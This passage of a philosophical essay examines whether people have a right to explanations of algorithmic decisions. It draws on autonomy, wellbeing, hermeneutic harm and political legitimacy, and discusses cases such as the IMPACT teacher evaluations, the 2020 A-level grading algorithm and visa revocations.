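The second premise is too strong, because a company could also earn trust by guaranteeing compensation or submitting to outside inspection. Kim and Routledge reply that someone with only a promise of compensation might never discover that they were owed any. That is a good reason to want explanations, but it doesn't show that only explanations can earn trust. They also concede that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary. Nobody asks a defendant to consent to a risk score, and a teacher can hardly refuse to be evaluated by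 her district. The consent argument is therefore weakest in institutions people can't avoid, which are the ones Vredenburgh's argument covers best.

Rubel and colleagues instead propose a Reasonable Endorsement Test, under which people may be subjected to a decision system only if principles they could all reasonably endorse would allow it. People can endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because it is a fair term of cooperation. Whether a system passes depends mainly on how reliable it is, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how high the stakes are, and whether it burdens some groups more than others without good reason.

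IMPACT does badly on all of them. The American Statistical Association notes that most studies attribute only about 1% to 14% of the variability in test scores to teachers. In the city's poorest ward, 88% of students came from low-income families, and teachers are not responsible for hunger or homelessness. The scores could end a career, and the burden probably fell hardest on teachers in the poorest wards, where minority teachers tend to work. One fourth-grade teacher, Alyson Perschke, did so well in classroom observations that her evaluators asked to film her as an example, but her value-added score lowered her overall rating to average.

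None of these complaints is about opacity. Teachers could reasonably have refused to endorse the model even if the district had published it and given every teacher a perfectly clear account of her score. Rubel and colleagues therefore defend a claim to information separately, and divide that claim into two parts.

The first part concerns practical agency, the ability to act on one's plans and values. If a system has restricted what people can do in an important part of life, they have a claim to information about it that would help them correct or soften its effects. The Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor of Arkansas for a job after a background-check company, ChoicePoint, confused her with a Catherine Taylor in Illinois who faced a drugs charge. Once she knows that such companies mix up people with similar names, she can warn the next employer or supply a better report herself. But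 ChoicePoint refused to change its sources, so the same error could recur even if she understood its cause. Rubel and colleagues therefore add a claim to have false data corrected.

The second part concerns cognitive agency, the ability to make sense of one's own life. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The building manager's screening product reported that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record, without showing what the record was. No court had ever convicted him. The manager turned him down, and by the time Arroyo learned why, it was too late to do much about it. Rubel and colleagues argue that she still had a claim to know, for the same reason that a kind lie can wrong someone even if it doesn't change what they do. This argument, unlike the one from planning, still applies to the applicant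 who learns that she is too old for GOV-1.

### How much of the model people need to see

The explanations these arguments support need little detail about a model's inner workings. Vredenburgh wants the high-level rules. Vaassen wants the dependencies that hold across many cases, such as applicants almost always needing a university degree, and points out that telling an applicant which numbered nodes her application had activated would be useless. Investigators can look for such dependencies without examining the model's internals, by recording how its outputs vary with its inputs. Taylor needed to know how ChoicePoint matched names. To understand her situation, Arroyo mainly needed to know that an automated check had decided it and that her son's condition had played no part.

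Kim and Routledge go a little further in. They illustrate their proposal with a simple scoring model, in which the output is a weighted sum of a person's characteristics:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is one characteristic, measured as a distance from the average, and each β is its weight in the model. A global explanation would list the characteristics with the largest weights, and a local explanation of one decision would list the largest products of weight and characteristic. Suppose income has a weight of 5 and length of credit history a weight of 2. An applicant whose income is half a unit below average and whose credit history is three units below average loses 2.5 points for income and 6 for credit history, so credit history accounts for most of her low score. The company needs to know the weights to work this out, but the applicant doesn't. A deep learning model has no single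 weight for credit history, so the company would need another way to estimate its influence.

A remedial explanation is the kind most likely to require examining the system's inner workings. The bank behind the Apple Card said it did not base decisions on gender, but a model can use a combination of other data as a stand-in for gender. A list of the most important factors might therefore not have shown Hansson why a woman with a better credit score got a lower limit. Kim and Routledge accept that a short list is inadequate if it hides something like this. To find it, somebody might have to examine the training data or the model itself, even if Hansson saw only the conclusion.

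### When the criteria have to be discovered

Vredenburgh's fourth condition was that the drawbacks of providing explanations be tolerable. In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that these drawbacks include worse decisions. An explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it independently). But for many decisions, people can't set the criteria in advance and have to discover them. They argue that in such cases reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy, for human decision-makers and, in a structurally similar way, for AI systems.

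A university panel choosing a researcher may realise only on meeting the candidates that one of them has an unusual mix of skills that the department badly needs. If the panel members have to give reasons an outsider can check, they may end up counting publications. Vaassen mentions a similar worry from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, that experts who must explain themselves to everyone will give only reasons that everyone can appreciate. Requiring an explanation for every decision might likewise mean giving up some of the unexpected patterns that machine learning finds.

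Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone is not enough to justify a general right to explanation. They still think institutions sometimes owe explanations that meet a demanding standard, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

Their objection has little force where an institution can set its own criteria, as the Australian government could for welfare debts. It has much more force against GOV-1, whose purpose is to discover who will do the job well. One reply is that a loss of accuracy may be worth it, since the student might accept a slightly worse selection system if she could prepare for it. But the good candidate whom that system wrongly rejects would also have a complaint, as would citizens who get worse officials, so whether the trade is worth it depends on how much accuracy is lost.

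A better reply is that an explanation can be true without being complete. If the government tells students that GOV-1 almost never selects anyone without a degree, GOV-1 still selects people the same way, at least until students change their behaviour in response. The conflict with accuracy becomes serious when people demand an account of every factor that counted, because the institution may then have to use only criteria it can state. Vredenburgh asks for much less. The remaining difficulty is the applicant whose rejection had little to do with the factors the government can state, since she learns almost nothing about her own case from a partial explanation.

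### Whether people can use what they are told

Even a true explanation is no help to someone who can't interpret it. As Huang and Grote report, Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo argued in 2025 that interpreting explanations of algorithms correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the subject, which one can't expect of laypeople. They would rather have independent institutions establish that a system is safe, as happens with medicines. (*No right to an explanation*, by contrast, denies outright that people have such a right in most cases, as its abstract puts it.)

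How damaging this is depends on what a person wants to do. Most people can understand that one more internship would have got them an interview. Showing that a past decision was wrong is often harder. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue in a man called Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the prediction probably doesn't fit him. To argue this, he would have to know how vegan diets, anemia and thalassemia are connected.

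Vredenburgh's free experts are meant for people in his position, and Huang and Grote also recommend caseworkers, who could suggest which questions to put to the model. This answers much of the objection, but caseworkers cost money, and the person now relies on someone else's understanding. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that both counterfactuals and transparency create problematic dependence despite their promise to empower people. Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem for the right*, consider whether language models could make explanations cheaper. Vredenburgh would allow an AI system to act as the free expert where the stakes are lower, though its explanations would need to be true as well as fluent.

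People can rely on experts without losing control of their lives, as they do when they take advice from lawyers and doctors and still make their own decisions. Testing by an independent institution, which Grote and Paulo prefer, would protect people from bad systems without requiring them to understand anything. But the student would still not know whether to study abroad, even though GOV-1 would pass every such test.

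## Are people worse off when decisions about them go unexplained?

Rubel and colleagues argue that Carmen Arroyo was entitled to know why a building manager turned her son away, even if knowing would have done her no good. Another argument for explanations is that people are worse off without them. This argument is based on wellbeing, or how well a life goes for the person living it.

Wellbeing and autonomy often go together, but someone who freely puts their savings into a friend's doomed restaurant exercises autonomy and ends up worse off. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* uses a distinction between a morality of respect, which protects autonomous agents, and a morality of humanity, which protects beings whose lives can go well or badly. Some beings may fall only under the morality of humanity, and Mogensen argues that there could also be autonomous agents with no welfare to protect.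 If autonomy can exist without welfare, showing that explanations serve autonomy does not show that they make anyone better off.

### What an unexplained decision could cost

Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is, and the main theories differ on what the loan applicant loses if the bank won't say why it refused her.

According to hedonism, wellbeing depends on pleasure and suffering. On this view, the bank's silence makes her worse off only to the extent that it distresses her, for example through worry, humiliation or nights spent going over the application form. If she isn't upset and just tries another bank, the silence hasn't made her worse off.

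Desire theories hold, very roughly, that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On this view, a woman who wants to know why a bank refused her is worse off if it doesn't tell her, because her desire is unfulfilled even on days when she doesn't think about it. The lack of an explanation does not make someone worse off if they would rather not know.

Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Common examples are knowledge, friendship and achievement. Understanding the forces that shape one's life plausibly belongs on the list too, but it is hard to believe that every fact about a credit model does. A person gains much less from learning which of 300 variables most affected her credit estimate than from learning why her marriage ended.

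On all these theories, the lack of an explanation can also harm her indirectly. If an explanation would have helped her get the loan next time, then without it she may be unable to buy a house. But the theories disagree about false explanations. Suppose the bank tells her, falsely, that her income was too low, and she never finds out. For a hedonist, the lie is as good for her as the truth if it comforts her equally. On a desire theory, she is worse off because she wanted the real reason and did not get it, although she thinks she did. On an objective list theory, she is worse off because she has a false belief instead of understanding. Wellbeing therefore gives us a reason to prefer true explanations only if it depends on more than how people feel, or if false explanations tend to have bad effects later.

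### Weighing explanations by their effects

In 2023 Devesh Narayanan proposed basing the whole demand for transparency on welfare. On this view, making an AI system transparent is desirable to the extent that it tends to increase people's overall welfare, or that keeping it opaque tends to reduce it. Trust and accountability then matter because of their effects on welfare. This lets policymakers compare things that otherwise seem incomparable, such as a patient's relief at understanding a diagnosis and the delay caused by explaining it. They also then have to ask whether people can use what an institution tells them.

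Some disclosures make people's lives worse. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, badly designed transparency can overwhelm people and leave them exhausted and cynical, which it calls "transparency fatigue". It can also give them an illusion of control. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that transparency makes people conceal their actual reasons and invent others for the public. A loan officer might turn someone down on a hunch from long experience, but write "insufficient income" because it is easier to defend. Given that explanation, the applicant may spend a year trying to raise their income, which wasn't the reason for the rejection.

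A welfarist can count all of these harms, but because she adds up everyone's welfare, harm to one person can be outweighed by gains to others. If an opaque model keeps thousands of people out of loans they could not repay, their gains may be far larger than one applicant's distress, and on this view the bank would be right to use the model without giving her an explanation. Vredenburgh's right to explanation is meant to protect people from being outweighed in this way. The welfarist can reply that the bank could keep its model and still tell the applicant something useful at little cost, and that everyone benefits from institutions that answer questions. But then the strength of the applicant's claim to an explanation depends on estimates of harms and benefits, and making those estimates requires knowing how much an unexplained decision hurts.

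### The pain of not being able to make sense of it

In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) describe one way unexplained decisions can hurt people, which they call hermeneutic harm. They define it as the pain people suffer when, for a long time, they can't make sense of something that has happened to them. It is a secondary harm, meaning that it arises from trying to deal with an earlier event, as trauma can follow a mugging. The event need not be objectively harmful, so an AI system can cause hermeneutic harm even if it is unbiased and works exactly as its developers intended.

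Their account of sense-making comes from psychology. People have general expectations about how things go and how others ought to treat them. When an event doesn't fit, they can revise either their understanding of the event or their expectations. If someone suddenly leaves in the middle of dinner, the other diners are puzzled until they hear that his father has been taken ill. Hermeneutic harm can occur when a mismatch lasts and the person can't resolve it either way.

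Rebera and colleagues imagine a highly qualified man whom a multinational summarily rejects for a job. The human resources team tells him that an AI hiring system based its decision on a massive number of weighted data points, and that nobody can say which ones or how it weighted them. He had expected there to be a good reason for turning down such a strong application. There may have been one, and he may be a weaker candidate than he believed, or the system may assess candidates poorly. He can't tell which, so he doesn't know whether to change his opinion of himself or of the company.

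In another of their cases, a bank rejects a small business owner's loan application and agrees to send her an "AI Decision Report". The report is a huge data file in a format she doesn't know how to open. At a meeting, the bank's IT team identifies many of the features and some of the weightings the model used, but can't tell her precisely how particular parts of her application affected the result. The bank has disclosed far more than the multinational did, but she still doesn't understand the decision. Rebera and colleagues suggest that such an explanation could even make things worse, by showing her how little sense she can make of decisions about her own life.

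They then change the story so that a bank manager invites the owner to her office, explains the refusal clearly and honestly using the details of the application, answers objections, and goes through other ways to get credit. The owner still has no loan and may still disagree with the bank's criteria, but she can probably come to terms with the decision.

The bank manager, however, not only gives true reasons but also treats the owner with respect and suggests where else to borrow. The owner might have felt nearly as good after a respectful conversation and some good leads, without any explanation of the refusal. Rebera and colleagues think the manner of an explanation matters because it shows the recipient that she is more than a profile in a system, but they don't separate the benefit of being respected from the benefit of knowing why.

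### How good is the evidence?

There is little evidence on this question. Rebera and colleagues use invented cases to argue that AI systems can cause hermeneutic harm, and they don't estimate how often it happens. The real cases they cite are much more serious. In a 2010 study by Paul Stretesky and colleagues, people who had lost loved ones to unsolved murders were frustrated when the justice system limited their access to information, and the lack of it prolonged their grieving. Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in apartheid South Africa, told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission: "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

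These cases make it credible that not knowing why can add to the pain of the original loss, but they are weak evidence that it does so for someone whose credit card application has failed. Rebera and colleagues accept that people brush off countless minor harms, and that the search for meaning after a bad event is common but not universal. Leaving most automated refusals unexplained probably does little or no further harm. Harm is more likely when the decision overturns a person's view of their own life, as when a school district dismisses a teacher who thought she was good at her job.

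To find out, researchers would need to hold the decision fixed and vary what people are told about it. Some could receive a true reason, others a false but plausible one, others a kind letter with no reason, and the rest a bare refusal. The researchers would then have to follow them for months, since a survey on the day of the refusal would mostly measure disappointment. Asking whether the decision felt fair would not be enough. The owner who met the bank manager might accept her refusal even if the bank's criteria were unfair, so a high score for perceived fairness could reflect only how well the manager handled the meeting.

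### Would a comforting falsehood do as well?

Rebera and colleagues concede that the truth of an account is "of secondary importance" for making sense of an event. It matters more that the account is coherent and fits the person's other beliefs. Even calling something bad luck can help, although it hardly explains anything. If the multinational told the rejected candidate that another applicant had ten more years of experience, he might stop brooding even if no such applicant existed.

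One answer is that a false explanation may be found out. The candidate might meet the person who got the job and learn that she had just left university. He would then be as puzzled as before, and he would also know that the company had lied to him. Rebera and colleagues say that a wildly untrue account is more likely to conflict with a person's other beliefs and with what other people tell them. But a company can tell a more modest lie, and an applicant usually has no way to check it. Rebera and colleagues also warn that if researchers put too much weight on making explanations psychologically satisfying, bad actors will find it easier to deceive people.

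So hermeneutic harm gives institutions a reason to help people make sense of decisions, but the requirement to do so truthfully needs a largely separate justification. That could be autonomy, since people can't plan well around a false reason, or a theory that counts understanding itself as part of wellbeing.

Explanations, however good, also can't remove all of the harm. In another of Rebera and colleagues' cases, a self-driving car calculates that braking for a pedestrian would cause a pile-up behind it, so it hits her. She may fully understand why the car did this and still be unable to accept that a machine weighed her safety against other people's and decided to injure her. Rebera and colleagues argue that our expectations about how others ought to treat us are more fundamental than our expectation of an explanation, and that hermeneutic harm can't occur if those expectations about treatment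 are fully met. That seems too strong, because people also struggle to make sense of a sudden illness that is nobody's fault, unless "treatment" is stretched to include what nature does to them. Rebera and colleagues suggest that bodies offering therapeutic, legal or financial support might help, whatever caused the harm.

### Understanding the place where you work

A different argument holds that understanding is valuable even for people who feel no distress. In *Freedom at Work*, Vredenburgh imagines an unjust society with a trustworthy, omniscient oracle. The oracle correctly predicts that the society will be just within five years. It becomes just by letting an algorithmic system allocate benefits and burdens, but the system is too complex for anyone except an oracle to understand. Its members know that their society is just but not why. Vredenburgh thinks many people will still find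 this objectionable. Since nobody suffers an injustice, the objection can't be that explanations are needed to prevent one.

Vredenburgh's diagnosis draws on Hegel. People can't help taking some attitude to the institutions they live in, such as endorsement, indifference or opposition, and this "practical orientation" guides how they act. An orientation is appropriate when it fits what the institutions are really like. To have an appropriate orientation based on reasons rather than luck or habit, people need to understand why their institutions are good or bad. They are alienated when something systematically prevents them from understanding this, even if the institutions are good. In her view, grasping the explanation is part of having an appropriate orientation rather than a means to it, so explanations have noninstrumental value.

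Her example is school. A pupil who understands why so many years of school are good for children can relate to school freely and find meaning in it. If schools keep poor children poor, the pupil is better off knowing that too, just as it is better to know that a friend is only pretending to like you. Understanding also helps people do their jobs well. No job description covers every situation, so teachers have to fill the gaps with their own view of what teaching is for.

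Vredenburgh does not conclude that employers must open up their models, and says that much of the worry about technical opacity is misdirected. If nobody should stay in jail for lack of money, a defendant can know that the bail system is wrong without knowing how an algorithm set the amount. Sometimes the general rules do matter. Under Indiana's automated welfare system, denials doubled within three years, to more than a million. The system counted any paperwork error as a "failure to cooperate" and ended the person's benefits within a month. People did not need to examine the code to learn this rule, which helped show that the system's function was to police and punish poor people.

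Her main worry about AI at work is that it isolates and steers people. She takes the example of Ayesha, a gig worker in Hyderabad, from the book *Ghost Work* by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri. When Uber's software can't match a driver's selfie to his photo ID, perhaps because he has shaved off his beard, Ayesha is paid to judge whether both pictures show the same man. Platforms divide work so finely that people who label images may not know what the images are for and may have no colleague or manager to ask, whereas a worker given an unexplained order by a manager can at least question the manager. Uber steers drivers by hiding the destination and fare until they accept a ride, and by using badges and misleading messages about demand to keep them on the road.

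Some evidence suggests that workers resist this isolation. Gray and Suri found gig workers sharing tips in online forums, guiding friends to trustworthy platforms and collaborating on tasks, sometimes earning less as a result. This supports the idea that people want to understand and talk about their work, but it also shows that platforms don't fully prevent them from doing so. The most isolated kind of work is also far from typical. Vredenburgh cites US Federal Reserve figures showing that 13% of American adults earned money through an online platform in 2019. She describes mechanisms that tend to make work harder to understand, but does not measure how alienated workers are.

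Vredenburgh presents this as an argument about freedom. It is also an argument about wellbeing if freedom or understanding is one of the things that make a life go well. A hedonist would deny that either is, and could point out that a warehouse worker who learns that her job serves a bad purpose may be less happy afterwards. Vredenburgh accepts that no amount of transparency makes it rational to identify with such a job. She thinks the worker still gains something, including the knowledge that others share her position, which can be a basis for acting together.

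The oracle case is also less clear than it looks, because someone who objects to the incomprehensible society may simply fear that the system will go wrong next year and nobody will notice. The oracle promised that society would become just but didn't say for how long. If it guaranteed justice forever, the society would probably still seem to lack something, but perhaps not much. Vredenburgh reports that scheduling software often sets workers' shifts only the night before, and many workers would give up a full understanding of the software for a week's notice.

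### Options a person can really use

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which looks at what people are able to do and be. Huang and Grote explain that functionings are the things a person may value, such as being healthy or having a job, and capabilities are the real options a person has for achieving them. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply the approach to AI in general and ask whether a system enhances people's ability to advance their life plans and wellbeing. Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien applied it to recourse in 2022. They argue, according to Huang and Grote, that recommendations about how to get a better decision give people options, provided that people can act on the recommendations and that these are diverse enough to suit different preferences about time and cost.

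An explanation can let someone choose an option that often existed already. The refused applicant could have paid off a credit card whether or not the bank told her that this would get her the loan, but the option is of little use to her if she doesn't know about it.

This approach is more demanding than one that requires only a correct explanation. Suppose a bank tells two applicants that they would have got their loans if their incomes had been $5,000 higher. One can take extra shifts, but the other cares for a disabled parent and can't. The explanation is true for both applicants but gives only the first a new option. The approach also avoids a weakness of theories based on feelings and desires. Someone who has been refused without explanation all her life may no longer be upset or want to know why, but she still lacks options that other people have.

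Options can disappear when many people pursue them at once. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) notes that most research on recourse considers how one individual would need to change, although many people may be seeking recourse from the same provider. If a bank can make only 100 more loans and 300 applicants follow its advice, at least 200 of them will make the changes and still not get a loan, even though the bank accurately told each of them what would have changed its decision at the time. To give them a real option, the bank would have had to tell them about the competition or limit how many people it encouraged.

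### What wellbeing adds to autonomy

The capability argument overlaps heavily with the argument from planning, since both are about giving people something to act on. The appeal to wellbeing adds the most when a person has little or nothing to plan. For example, a hospital's system for assigning beds might move a patient with severe dementia to another ward. An explanation will not help him run his life or appeal against the move, but he may be less afraid if a nurse sits down with him and tells him in simple words what is happening.

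If explanations are also meant to support people's wellbeing, institutions have reason to care about timing and tone, which hardly matter if the purpose is only to supply facts for planning. Rebera and colleagues cite Mark Coeckelbergh, who holds that only humans can ultimately give satisfactory explanations. He concludes that developers should make systems interpretable to people who can then explain them to others. A language model could perhaps imitate the bank manager's conversation, but Rebera and colleagues doubt that it would be sincere. Keeping human explainers costs money and removes part of the reason for automating decisions.

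An explanation can sometimes leave a person worse off. A rejected job applicant may be better off not reading that the model ranked him 4,112th out of 4,120, though an applicant who likes to plan might want to know. The company can't tell in advance whether an applicant would want the explanation, so it would do better to offer it and let him decide whether to read it.

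## What do those who hold power owe the people they decide about?

A skilled investor might manage her friend's money much better than he does, but she still has no right to take over his bank account. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use an example like this to argue that deciding well for other people does not entitle anyone to decide for them. While the arguments from autonomy and wellbeing start from what a decision subject needs, other philosophers ask what people who hold power over others must do to hold it rightly.

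### Power that people can check

Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. AI lets fewer people have larger effects on more lives. An individual who wanted to influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions once had to go through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could do it by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

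Lazar argues that those who hold power must use it for good ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it. He calls the second requirement procedural legitimacy and the third proper authority. (Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for what Lazar calls authority.) Procedural legitimacy requires limits on what the powerful may do, rules that people know in advance and officials apply consistently, and ways to challenge decisions and remove those who make them. Authority comes from authorisation, usually through democratic processes. A sufficiently important goal can override these standards, but Lazar thinks that is rare.

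Explanations matter because the people who authorise power must be able to find out whether its holders are using it legitimately and with authority, which Lazar calls a publicity requirement. Otherwise they can't hold officials to the rules. Authorising someone is also like giving consent, which counts for little when people don't know what they are consenting to. Lazar adds that people who can't tell whether an official treats them as equals do not have equal standing, even if the official does in fact treat everyone alike.

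That last claim seems too strong. A claimant still receives equal treatment when a scrupulous official handles her case in private, but she has no assurance of it and no way to respond if the treatment changes. That is a serious problem, so a weaker version of the argument still holds.

Lazar also imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter, and neither of you can show that he has any authority. The town has failed to give him any. A public register of constables would solve this without anyone having to explain how the program picked the names. It is often easier to make public who holds power than how a model works.

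Lazar and Vredenburgh differ most over who is owed an explanation. Vredenburgh argues that individuals have a right to one, as a means to informed self-advocacy, whereas Lazar thinks the duty is owed mainly to the political community, whose equality and authorisation are at stake. On Lazar's view, the powerful must be able to explain their decisions if called on, but they don't have to explain every one. The explanation has to be one that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, and an account of the whole system is often enough. Where disclosure would let people game a system, or help an enemy in wartime, the powerful can explain their decisions in confidence to the community's representatives. A parliamentary committee could then find out why a claim was refused, even though the claimant might never be told.

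The community needs to know several things about a system:

- which rules it applies, since the Australian welfare-debt software applied one that the government had no business using;
- what data it relies on, since a person's browsing history, for example, plausibly shouldn't affect their credit;
- whether it treats like cases alike, which investigators can test by changing someone's race and holding the relevant facts constant;
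- whether a trivial change in the data, or an arbitrary choice between equally good models, would have reversed the result; and
- which people made the choices that led to the outcome, and who authorised them.

Lazar thinks institutions can already provide these kinds of explanations. Most concern the people and procedures around a model, and outsiders can check some of the rest by experiment.

Lazar is less comfortable with models that even AI scientists can't understand. He argues that a community relying on them is like someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and does well by luck. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison is a little unfair to a community that has tested its model for years and chosen it on the evidence, since the believer in horoscopes has no such reason. Still, the community's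 citizens couldn't say what considerations their government was acting on in their name.

### Grounds that citizens could share

Lazar cares most that officials put their reasons on the record, so that people can object to them. A stricter tradition, which goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls, also restricts which reasons are acceptable. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Officials must be able to defend those essentials with public reasons, which appeal to common sense, uncontroversial science and shared political values such as equal rights. A reason that only members of one religion could accept isn't a public reason.

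Reuben Binns applied this idea to algorithms in 2018. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he proposed that public reasons give decision-makers and decision subjects common ground when they disagree, and so limit what decision-makers may do. Jocelyn Maclure also argues that AI systems need explanations to be democratically legitimate. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) concludes that an organisation can't justify using AI in certain public contexts by appealing to its private goals alone. He also concludes that those who develop and deploy such systems have a duty to test them beforehand and explain their performance in nontechnical terms, so that the public can debate them.

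People can't judge the grounds for a rule unless they know the rule, but how much detail they need is less clear. Suppose a credit model gives lower scores to people who shop at a certain discount store, and the lender has no idea why those shoppers default more often. The lender can still give a public reason for using the model, because it predicts repayment in tests and because bad loans hurt borrowers too. A shopper who has always paid her debts will reply that this defends the model but not the rule about the store. Public reason doesn't settle whether the lender has to defend the model or the rule.

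Stone and Mittelstadt object more generally that Rawls meant public reasons to settle fundamental questions, such as which basic rights citizens have, while designing an AI system raises much more detailed ones. Public reasons work only if they can settle most of the questions they are applied to. The designers of a tool that predicts reoffending, for example, have to weigh wrongly flagging people who would not reoffend against missing people who will. Reasonable people disagree about this, partly because they disagree about how prison affects people and how much harm crime does. Gabriel would reply that AI now helps to run courts, welfare and credit, which belong to what Rawls called the basic structure of society. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that this is true of some AI systems but not most. They prefer democratic authorisation, which gives everyone equal influence and can settle a question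 while people still disagree about the answer.

Their objection counts against using public reason to pick the right design. It is weaker if public reason only rules designs out, and Binns himself describes public reason as a constraint. An official who set the error rates to keep an unpopular minority in jail would have no public reason for doing so, even if several other settings were defensible.

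### Giving each person due consideration

A system might follow defensible rules, with proper authority, and still ignore something important about the person affected. Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which automated systems sometimes violate. On their account, some of these duties concern evidence and require decision-makers to be accurate, to take available evidence into account and to avoid using morally inadmissible evidence. Others are practical and concern how a decision-maker responds to the person in choosing what to do.

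*Responsibility and automated decision making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) gives the example of students, who can sometimes get favourable loans despite having no credit history. An applicant who meets a financial adviser can mention that she is a student and prove it, even if the adviser forgets to ask. An automated system that doesn't collect this information can't take it into account.

A duty of consideration is different from a duty to explain. A bank could weigh everything relevant about an applicant and then refuse to tell her anything, which would meet the first duty and breach the second. Or it could send her an accurate explanation showing that it ignored her letter, and she would still have a complaint because it had not considered what she wrote.

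Opacity matters on this view because it makes the duty hard to keep. A loan officer who can't tell which facts produced a score can't be sure that it reflects the applicant's evidence, or that it doesn't depend on something the bank should have disregarded. Behrends and colleagues conclude that there is a weighty reason against opaque systems, which other reasons could presumably outweigh. But a simple scorecard with no box for student status is transparent and fails the student just as badly. Making a system explainable may reveal a failure of consideration, but someone still needs the time and discretion to correct it.

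### Explanations that give power away

Lazar treats explanation as a check on power, but Pamuk argues that some explanations increase power. She distinguishes power-to, the ability to bring about what one wants, from power-over, the ability to change what somebody else does. A counterfactual explanation gives recipients more power-to, but it can also give the state more power over them.

Suppose a child-protection algorithm told parents what they had to do to keep their child, such as arrive on time for appointments, give up alcohol, get mental health treatment or move house. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them, and they would have no caseworker to argue with. Usually several changes would alter a prediction, so whoever decides which ones to mention also steers the family. If the system recommends the change judged best for the family,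 it is paternalistic. If it recommends the smallest change that crosses the decision threshold, Pamuk says, it fails to give their interests due consideration. Parents who comply also make the algorithm more accurate, which makes it harder to reform.

Much of this power comes from the state's ability to take the child, and the parents would be no freer if the agency kept its criteria secret. They might do more to please it, since they wouldn't know what it wanted. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual increases what people can achieve. Her point is strongest where an agency uses the explanation to direct behaviour it could not openly regulate, such as where a family lives. Giving parents several options, and someone they can question about them, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

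Technical transparency has a different drawback. An agency can disclose a model's inputs and architecture, and use a simpler model to estimate how much each input mattered. But most citizens and many officials can't interpret the results, so they depend on experts, who often come from the companies that built the system. These experts choose what to emphasise and what counts as bias, and voters can't remove them.

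Pamuk wants officials to give a system-level justification instead. They would explain why they set up the system, what they told it to optimise, how they trained it and how it distributes benefits and burdens, and they would defend these choices by appeal to political values, which could be partisan. Here Pamuk disagrees with Binns, who appeals to reasons nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks that approach leaves citizens as passive recipients. The public would use hearings, elections, protests and the press to decide whether the justification was good enough.

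Pamuk calls Lazar's view forensic because it judges a system by standards already settled. She thinks an algorithm that creates new winners and losers is more like a new policy, whose standards are open to political argument. The contrast is a bit overdrawn, since Lazar also wants the value judgements in a system's design disclosed so that citizens can reject them. They disagree more about who should hear the explanation. Lazar would sometimes let representatives hear it in private, while Pamuk wants the public to hear it.

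### Three public systems

Pamuk tests the proposal on three real systems. One is "Catch and Revoke", a policy that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in March 2025. The government would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of those the AI identified. It revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, according to news reports. The government gave students no evidence. At first it cited a 1952 immigration law, and later it mentioned only a criminal-records check.

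A student given a counterfactual explanation might learn that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted two phrases from her posts. Other students would learn to avoid those phrases, and the government would gain control over what they said without defending the policy. A technical disclosure might show that the model gave heavy weight to verses from the Quran. That would look like bias, but it might take experts to work out whether it was. Pamuk would ask the government how it defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used to train the system, which nationalities it affected most and how many innocent students it was prepared to expel to catch one sympathiser.

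Those are the questions a voter should ask. A student who lost her visa for quoting a slogan she was criticising also needs to know which post the government relied on, and even a complete and honest justification of the system wouldn't tell her that.

In 2020 the UK government cancelled A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places in England, because of the pandemic. The exams regulator's algorithm assigned grades using each school's past results, teachers' rankings of their pupils and earlier exam performance. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the overall distribution close to previous years. According to Pamuk, this explanation let people trace the unfairness to particular choices and the officials who made them. After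 public protests, the head of the regulator and the education department's top civil servant left their posts.

In this case, a system-level account clearly helped people hold officials responsible. It is hard to say how much of the anger the account caused, because students could already see that their grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. Pamuk also notes that the algorithm was a fairly simple formula, not machine learning, so officials could say why large schools did badly. With a neural network, they might have known their aims but been unable to explain how those aims led to that result.

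Pamuk also uses the case against Lazar, because the public rightly thought the algorithm unfair even though it had proper authorisation, followed rules and didn't discriminate on legally protected grounds. But Lazar requires officials to treat like cases alike and ignore morally irrelevant differences, whether or not the law protects them. So Lazar could also object that two equally good students could get different grades because earlier pupils at their schools had done better or worse.

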